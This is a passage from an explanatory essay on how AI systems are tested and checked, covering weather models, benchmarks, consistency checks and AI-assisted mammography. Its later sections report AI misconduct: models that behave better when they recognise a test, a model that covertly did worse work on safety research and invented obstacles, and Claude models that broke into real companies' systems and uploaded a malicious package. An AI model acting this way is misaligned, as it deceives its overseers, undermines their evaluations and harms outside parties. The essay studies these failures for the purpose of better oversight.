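At 72 hours, the human forecasters improved on the baseline by 72 per cent and DeepMind's model by 77 per cent. The humans were slightly ahead only at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the two were equally accurate at one day, and at five days DeepMind's average error was 22 per cent smaller than the humans'. Hogsett said in the Q&A that the official forecast surpassed any individual model, but these figures do not support that claim for storm tracks.

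Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Florida television station Local 10, reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that the model's track forecasts had continued to beat the official ones that year. Up to 6 September, they were better by as much as 30 per cent at five days ahead, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The two were about equal at forecasting storm strength.

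These averages rest on fewer storms than the number of forecasts suggests. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and the comparison leaves out the first two because DeepMind's model was not yet available. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to have similar errors, so one storm can change a season's average. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Hurricane Melissa alone raised the main American physics model's average errors by 20 to 30 per cent for forecasts four to seven days ahead. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that only one Atlantic storm, Isaias, became a hurricane in 2026. According to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), DeepMind's model predicted the time of its landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while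 the physics-based ensembles were at least a day late. The model's lead over two seasons and two oceans is much better evidence than its forecast of this one storm.

Average error also doesn't measure how steady a model's forecasts are from one run to the next, which matters to forecasters. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts jumped back and forth between runs while the official track moved steadily east. The hurricane center gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours.

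### Where the models do worse

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs physics and AI models side by side. It publishes verification statistics on its website and presents a yearly summary to advisers from its member states, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* reports that the AI system predicts temperature near the ground better than the physics system when scored against weather station observations, but predicts wind speed less well.

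AI forecasts of hurricanes are similarly uneven. In 2025 ECMWF's AI model had lower track errors than the official American forecast, but it predicted storm strength no better than the baseline. Lowry attributes much of this weakness to training data that describe the atmosphere too coarsely to capture a hurricane's core, and to training that minimises average error, which tends to make forecast storms weaken too quickly. DeepMind had added records of past hurricanes' strength to its own model's training data. Even so, human forecasters had smaller intensity errors than any model up to four days ahead for Melissa, one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, as Reinhart shows in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*.

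A good record can also stop being reliable evidence when the inputs change. ECMWF put an AI model into operation in February 2025. It performed very well at first, but then began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which staff called "rain pox". In a presentation, ECMWF (2026) traced the fault to an update of its physics system that had altered the soil-moisture figures fed to the AI model. The model had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain. Presumably the link had done little harm while the soil figures resembled those in training, so it did not show up in the earlier scores. A similar fault in a system that screens loan applications might be harder to notice than misplaced rain.

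Researchers disagree most about how well AI models forecast extreme weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) points out that physics equations do not change when weather breaks a historical record. An AI model, however, learns from a few decades of past weather and might fail on anything more extreme. Early in 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and concluded that the AI models were worse.

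The result depends heavily on the score. Suppose tomorrow has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a record 42 degrees and will otherwise reach 30. Developers usually train AI weather models to minimise squared error, which here means forecasting the average, 31.2 degrees, and never the record. A single run of a physics model gives one possible version of tomorrow, so over many such days, such runs will forecast about as many records as occur, but often on the wrong days.

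Suppose the high is 42°C on one day in ten and 30°C on the rest, and an office scores only the days that reached 42. A forecaster who says "42" every day gets a perfect score. Over all the days, that forecaster's average squared error is 129.6, ten times the 12.96 of someone who always says 31.2. Meteorologists call this the forecaster's dilemma, because people judged only on disasters do best by always predicting one. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the physics model tended to score better when only actual records were counted, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. One of those scores is also biased, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. Most of the difference between the models came from poor calibration, and little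 from an inability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones, so users could correct much of it.

A fairer test compares probabilistic forecasts from both kinds of model. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, did this for heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the better of two AI systems improved on the physics system's Brier score for record heat by 24 per cent. Between 39 and 45 per cent of actual records were hotter than all of the physics system's simulated outcomes, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the AI system. For heat, at least, the supposed weakness seems to have come mainly from how researchers had compared the models. The study covers a single year and does not settle the question for wind.

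### Forecasting world events

Weather models predict the same few things every day. Language models, which learn from text, can also give probabilities for elections, prices and wars. Testing them on past events is risky because the answers may be in their training text. ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by using only questions about events that have not happened yet.

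In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, after adjusting for question difficulty. A calibrated forecaster who always gave the more likely outcome an 89 per cent chance would score about 0.098, and one who always gave it 91 per cent would score about 0.082. Extending the trend, the institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026. That forecast was about right if Alexander's account of the standard questions is correct.

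AI systems with this kind of accuracy can still be poorly calibrated elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Nel put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five leading models. All five were overconfident. The best calibrated had an average calibration error of 12 percentage points, and only one model beat a forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of the outcome as the probability.

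Training explains some of this. Developers first train a language model to assign probabilities to the next word in a text, using a proper scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities. They then train it further to give answers that people prefer, and people may well prefer confident ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions averaged 0.7 percentage points before the further training and 7.4 afterwards.

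Developers can put the incentive back. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state their confidence along with each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

Any other stated confidence lowers the expected reward. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the expected reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. In the experiments, rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it without reducing accuracy.

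### When a test stands in for the job

Most answers from AI systems cannot be checked against a measurement such as a gauge reading or a hurricane's track. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key.

A benchmark becomes less useful once its questions leak into the training text, just as a chick-sexing exam would if it used the same photographs every year. Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing about 1,200 new problems to match a popular set in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that could more readily reproduce the old questions tended to drop more. Keeping questions secret helps prevent leaks, but it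 also makes it harder for outsiders to check the test for mistakes.

Tests often contain mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) reports a manual review of a widely used test of general knowledge and estimates that 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors. In virology, 57 per cent of the questions examined did. Such errors matter little when models score 50 per cent, but they matter a good deal once scores pass 90. If the key is wrong on five questions in 100, a system that answers everything correctly will score 95. A system that scores 97 must have given at least two of the key's wrong answers, which may be a sign of leakage.

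Even a clean test with a perfect answer key may have little to do with the job. Professional chick sexers did poorly when tested on photographs, and an AI system can do well on examination questions but badly at the work they are supposed to represent. To reduce this problem, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, which tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

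The best agent in the original study succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, and that its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 per cent. With 240 projects, chance might move a score by about six points either way, which is too little to explain the improvement.

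The index uses realistic projects, but they have no known answers to score against. Whether an animation is good enough is a matter of opinion, so the score is only as reliable as the evaluators, as at a wine show. The index also leaves out work that requires talking with the client, which is a large part of many jobs. A client who hires an agent with a 41 per cent success rate still has to find out which projects it failed.

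### Outcomes that come late, rarely or never

Some of the decisions that institutions might most like to hand over to AI produce almost no results to score. Suppose a system runs part of an electricity grid and could, on rare occasions, make a catastrophic mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* independent cases without such a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. So 300 clean cases suggest a failure rate below 1 per cent, but it would take about three million to suggest a rate below one in a million. One or two disasters can therefore show that a system is dangerous long before a clean record could show that it is safe.

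When outcomes arrive late, an institution can score an earlier measure instead, as screening programmes do when they count cancers found before the next screen. It then has to assume that systems that do well on the early measure will also do well on the later outcomes. By the time those outcomes arrive and can confirm this, the developer will probably have replaced the system several times.

The decision itself hides other outcomes. An employer who uses an AI system to reject job applicants will find out which of its hires were poor choices, but not which of the applicants it rejected would have done well. More data on the people it hired won't help. The employer could hire a few rejected applicants at random and see how they do, much as one screening clinic recalled all its disputed cases. But each of these hires may be a poor choice, and nobody would agree to this method where a wrong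 acceptance could kill people.

The remaining option is rehearsal, in which engineers put a system through thousands of simulated emergencies with known right answers and score it as strictly as they like. The scores predict its performance in a real emergency only if it would behave the same way there, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

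## Retesting AI systems without their knowledge

Anyone who rehearses emergencies with an AI system has an advantage over the organisers of a wine show, because a fresh copy of a model retains nothing from the last trial unless the developer gives it a lasting memory or trains it on the earlier results. Hodgson's judges tasted 12 test glasses a year, from four wines. An examiner can give a model the same case thousands of times, reword it, or change only one detail.

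Repeating a prompt shows how much the model's answers vary by chance, since the software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. Paraphrasing the prompt shows whether the answer depends on the wording. Asking separate questions whose answers must be logically consistent can expose a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer to any of them.

### Right once and right every time

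*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repetition with rewording. The test has 136 families of four questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a family pose the same task with different names, order or layout, and sometimes have different answers. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times and calculated how often a model would be right four times out of four.

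Answering a question correctly on all of four tries is much harder than answering it correctly once. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83 per cent on a single try. But there are 15 ways to pick four tries from the six, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the model's score for four correct tries is 33 per cent.

The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, they averaged 86 per cent. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

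| Model | One try | Same question, four tries all right | Whole family, 16 tries all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did better than that because they tended to fail the same questions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely drops when it has to repeat an answer, so asking it again would rarely expose a mistake, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's drops 16 points. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions a model never got right, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

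Rewording a question exposed mistakes that repeating it would have missed. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 tries. An examiner who used only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

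The test overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. It also can't show whether people are more consistent, because nobody retested the four people who took part. They tried one question from each family and got 91 per cent right.

### Answers that have to fit together

Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. In a separate session, it gives an 85 per cent chance that they will hold half or fewer. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 115. Whatever the true chance is, the two errors must total at least 15 percentage points, so at least one answer is wrong by 7.5 points or more. An examiner can establish this without waiting for 2035.

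The examiner can also improve the pair of forecasts without knowing which one is wrong. Taking 7.5 points off each gives 22.5 and 77.5 per cent. If women win a majority, the total squared error falls from 1.2125 to 1.2013, and if they don't, it falls from 0.1125 to 0.1013. The gain is the same either way, half the square of the 0.15 excess. However, one of the two forecasts may get worse, as the first does in moving from 30 to 22.5 per cent if women win a majority.

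The Senate question comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which proposed such checks for systems that are better at a task than their examiners. The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Even a novice knows that rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling can't change who is winning. The researchers tried this with 200,000 such positions. In 0.6 per cent of them, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

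The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to decide whether suspects should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A worse record should not help a suspect get bail, even if lawyers might disagree about whether any of these suspects deserved it.

On forecasts like the Senate pair, GPT-3.5's two probabilities added up to a total more than 20 points away from 100 per cent in 52.6 per cent of cases, compared with 10.9 per cent for the newer GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues repeated some questions word for word and found that chance variation explained less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering cut its failures on these pairs from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but large disagreements between its answers to paraphrases of the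 same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with the ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They wrote a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to pass some of the checks, but the adjusted forecasts did no better on the others and were no more accurate. Still, models with fewer inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. Consistency may therefore indicate early which forecasters to trust on questions that take years to resolve.

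The simplest checks soon became too easy. By October 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reported that most of the models it tested did extremely well on two of them, including whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up correctly. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models a harder check. A model might read a news source's past record and then estimate, in separate sessions, how likely the source is to be careful and how likely its latest report is to be true in either case. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent chance that the source is careful, and a 90 per cent chance that the report is true if the source is careful and 50 per cent if it is not. Its overall estimate that the report is true should then be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50, or 74 per cent. For the two most consistent models, the direct answer was on average within two percentage points of the calculated one. Others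 had much larger gaps, mostly on problems that required several steps.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to test whether these gaps were just due to phrasing. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's were more likely to persist, and asking again would not help. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, so someone could use the gaps to identify doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

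Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, made forecasts more consistent and more accurate by training a second model to reconcile a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to related questions. This removed 82 to 90 per cent of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent from averaging ten runs of the same question. Most of the 9.3 per cent gain depended on letting the second model read the forecaster's written reasoning as well as its probabilities.

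A forecaster who knows nothing can pass these checks by answering "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question and to its opposite, because the two answers always add up to 100 per cent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more consistent. If a developer trains a model on the checks, a good result is probably weaker evidence of its accuracy than it was for the models of 2024.

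### When the model recognises the test

A fresh copy of a model has no memory of an earlier trial, but it may detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The California wine judges also knew the fair was testing them, but they did not know which glasses were repeats, so they could not take special care over those.

In their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use. They showed models a mixture of transcripts from both. On a scale where 0.5 means guesswork and 1 means perfect separation, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The same year, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to the task. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*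 reports that such actions became about 30 times rarer, but that a model would often realise its alignment was being tested. It was therefore unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. According to its system card, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the model also showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. A better score from such a model could mean that it behaves better or that it recognises more of the tests.

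Repeating a test more times doesn't correct the error that arises when a model recognises the test and behaves better. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and 1 per cent of those it takes to be tests, and that it recognises 80 per cent of tests. The examiner will see misbehaviour in 2.8 per cent of trials (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). If the model never mistakes real work for a test, the true rate in use is 10 per cent. Running the test 100,000 times would give a very precise estimate of the 2.8 per cent rate, but would not bring it closer to 10.

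Comparing two versions of the same task can reveal more than repeating one version. OpenAI did this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), after its staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, describing the work in one version as research to make AI more capable and in the other as safety research. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in the first version and about 10 per cent in the second, and it did not say that it was doing worse work.

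The difference between the versions shows that the model could do better on the safety version. Someone who had seen only that version would probably have concluded that the tasks were too hard for it. An examiner would need a fairly large test to detect a six-point gap, because with fewer than about 250 independent items in each version, the gap is less than twice its typical chance error. OpenAI found almost no gap in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In GPT-6 Astra, the gap had grown during training and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

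### Taking the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

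The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic at first accepted that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It changed its mind after a series of retests described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly read the incoming evidence that way in only 1 per cent of its actions.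 It could recognise evidence of real systems, but the preceding context affected how it interpreted that evidence.

The researchers then replayed parts of the incident and, just before Mythos 5 committed itself to the upload, added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of replays. It gave up that route to the upload only when a line of text stated outright that the host was on the public internet. If the belief in a simulation had been driving the model's actions, weakening that belief should have changed them, so the replays cast doubt on the model's own explanation.

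Whether Opus 4.7 acted against the real company depended mainly on permission. It did so in about 69 per cent of unaltered replays and 67 per cent of replays with an added record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

Repetition also showed that the reassuring outcome of the third incident was unusual. An unreleased research model had broken into an outside system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. Someone who read only the original transcript might have concluded that the model stops once it knows its target is real.

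Anthropic could not identify a single cause. It notes that much of a model's training takes place in simulations, so a model in doubt may tend to assume it is in one. If so, telling a model that an exercise is harmless is a poor safeguard when the exercise can reach real systems.

### Test cases from real use

Tests built from real cases should be harder for an AI system to recognise as tests, and they include situations that examiners did not think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff noticed during limited internal use of a model for long tasks. Pre-deployment tests had missed them. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and made other changes before restoring limited access.

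Tests that replay past incidents cover only what has already gone wrong, and a result on one case may not carry over to a similar one. Anthropic had its newer Claude Opus 5 continue transcripts from the points where older models had been about to do harm. Opus 5 declined to go on every time in Mythos 5's transcript, but almost never in the research model's. Because it was continuing another model's work, neither result may show what it would have done from the start.

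Starting from the beginning removes that difficulty but requires an artificial environment. Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise in which an automated examiner tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the later Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said it believed the situation was fake in some way. The newer models' lower rates are encouraging, but these runs can't show how any of the models would behave in a situation they believed was real.

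An institution that uses a model only for verdicts can avoid this problem by hiding the retest in ordinary work. A lender could run every hundredth loan application through a fresh copy of the model and compare the two answers, using only the first. Both copies would see the same genuine application, so nothing in it would reveal which answer was only for comparison. This would measure consistency on the applications the lender actually receives, though the sample would include few of the rare kinds. The method does not work for an agent that sends payments or deletes records, because a second run on the live system would repeat those actions.

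## Second opinions on and from AI systems

A lender that runs each application through two copies of one model learns whether the model is consistent, but the copies will share most of its mistakes. The lender needs a second opinion from a different model or a person to catch those shared mistakes. Breast screening programmes have long used second readings by people, and for more than two decades they have also tried to get second opinions from software.

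### Computer-aided detection

The early programs, called *computer-aided detection*, marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to re-examine. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women later diagnosed with cancer between screenings. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42 per cent of readings with the software's marks and 32 per cent without them, but they also recalled healthy women in 24 per cent of readings with the marks and 17 per cent without. The software had marked something in 82 per cent of the healthy women, so a mark was very weak evidence of cancer.

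A 2008 meta-analysis by Taylor and Potts found that computer-aided detection raised recalls without significantly increasing the number of cancers found. The number of false marks probably explains much of this. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, cite an earlier British study in which the software averaged 1.59 false marks per woman. At that rate, a radiologist reading the mammograms of 1,000 women would have to dismiss almost 1,600 false marks while looking for the about eight who have cancer. The newer Google system that Warren and colleagues tested averaged 0.12 false marks per woman.

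### Replacing, sorting and advising

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three uses of AI in screening. AI can replace one of the two radiologists, sort women by risk before anyone reads their images, or advise a radiologist who is still deciding.

In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that the radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI.

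Reading most mammograms only once might still have missed cancers that surfaced later, known as interval cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent. They estimated a 12 per cent fall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The AI method narrowly met this criterion, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

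Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both. Every extra cancer found raises sensitivity, including any that are overdiagnosed. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. The other six might have appeared at a later screen or not at all. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. It also cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks, because the AI group had both.

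The MASAI trial also tested only one product in one country. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI, and they will presumably not keep using the version tested in the trial.

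In Germany, the PRAIM study kept both radiologists and used AI only to advise them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 57 per cent of examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, a "safety net" alerted radiologists only if they had already read the images and judged them normal. Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts they saw, and doctors diagnosed 204 cancers as a result.

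After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and the other group 5.7, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group (3.74 against 3.83 per cent). Before adjustment, the cancer rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had more recalls (4.45 against 3.84 per cent). Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the cases tagged normal and then switched to other software for the rest. A randomised trial would have avoided this selection bias. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, and without interval cancer results the study can't show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding.

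Warren and colleagues tested AI as a replacement for the second reader. They took past mammograms from two London centres, paired the first reader's original decision with the AI system's, and had 22 readers arbitrate the disputed cases under each centre's usual rules. For comparison, the same readers arbitrated cases read by two people. The two methods performed about equally. No woman's care depended on these arbitrations, so the readers may have been more or less cautious than they would be at work.

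| Study | Job of the AI system | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Women recalled, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Sorted and advised | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.2% and 2.0% (first 80,033 women) |
| PRAIM | Advised | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | 3.7% and 3.8% (adjusted) |
| London study | Replaced the second reader | 7.8 and 7.6 | 3.9% and 4.2% |

A British trial called EDITH will compare two of these jobs with ordinary double reading. It had begun recruiting by 4 December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre will randomly assign whole clinic days to two human readers, to one human reader with AI as the second, or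 to AI sorting. The trial will also assign different AI products to centres at random, so the result will not depend on a single developer. Interval cancers will take more than three years to count, and by then the products will probably have changed.

### Drifting towards the machine

A radiologist who sees the software's opinion before deciding may simply adopt it, a tendency called *automation bias*. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for this by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82 and 46 per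 cent.

Every image came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how these radiologists would have graded the 12 images without one. Some of those images may have been harder to grade. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of brain scans with and without AI, and some of the AI findings were false. On the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 either way. With only three readers at each level of experience, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, and the experts in Dratsch's study were susceptible to it.

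PRAIM may contain slight evidence of the same bias in ordinary work. Among examinations that the software tagged as normal, radiologists found cancer in 20 of 154,891 in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 of 107,164 in the other group (2.3 per 10,000). Perhaps the "normal" tag made some readers less careful. But a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, and radiologists had chosen which viewer to use for each examination.

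The safety net guards against automation bias by withholding the software's assessment until the radiologist has made one, much as blinding keeps two human readers from influencing each other. Sorting cases by risk makes the bias harder to prevent, because a radiologist who knows that a batch is high-risk already knows part of the software's assessment and may recall women more readily as a result.

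### When two models make the same mistake

Many developers now use one language model to check another. How much this helps depends on whether the models go wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from *error consistency*, which is kappa, the measure of agreement used for wine judges, applied to whether answers are right or wrong. If *c* is the share of questions that two models either both get right or both get wrong, and *e* the share one would expect from independent mistakes, then

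error consistency = (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

If the two models are equally accurate, this equals the correlation *r* in the formula for two radiologists, where both miss a share *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*) of cases.

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 810 questions and both wrong on ten, so their expected agreement, *e*, would be 0.82. If testing shows that their actual agreement, *c*, is 0.92, error consistency is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56, and the share of questions both get wrong is 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or 6 per cent. A second model used to check the first would therefore miss 60 of the first model's 100 errors, instead of ten.

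Two wrong models may still give different answers, which would at least alert someone to a problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often wrong models agree, using more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among the wrong answers. On a set answered by 349 models, most of it with ten choices per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. At the 60 per cent rate, the models in the invented example would agree on a wrong answer to 36 questions in 1,000. Independent models that picked wrong answers at random would do so on about three.

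More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. It extends error consistency by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities a model gives each option. This is worrying because people are most likely to rely on AI checkers when models become too good for people to check.

Part of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. Kim and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test in which Gema and colleagues found many errors. If the key is wrong and two models give the right answer, they count as agreeing on a mistake. As models improve, such cases make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, but they counted departures from their own ratings as errors,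 and those ratings may have quirks that no model shares. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole effect, since most models failed the same version of one puzzle in *Humanity's First Exam*, even though its questions are easy.

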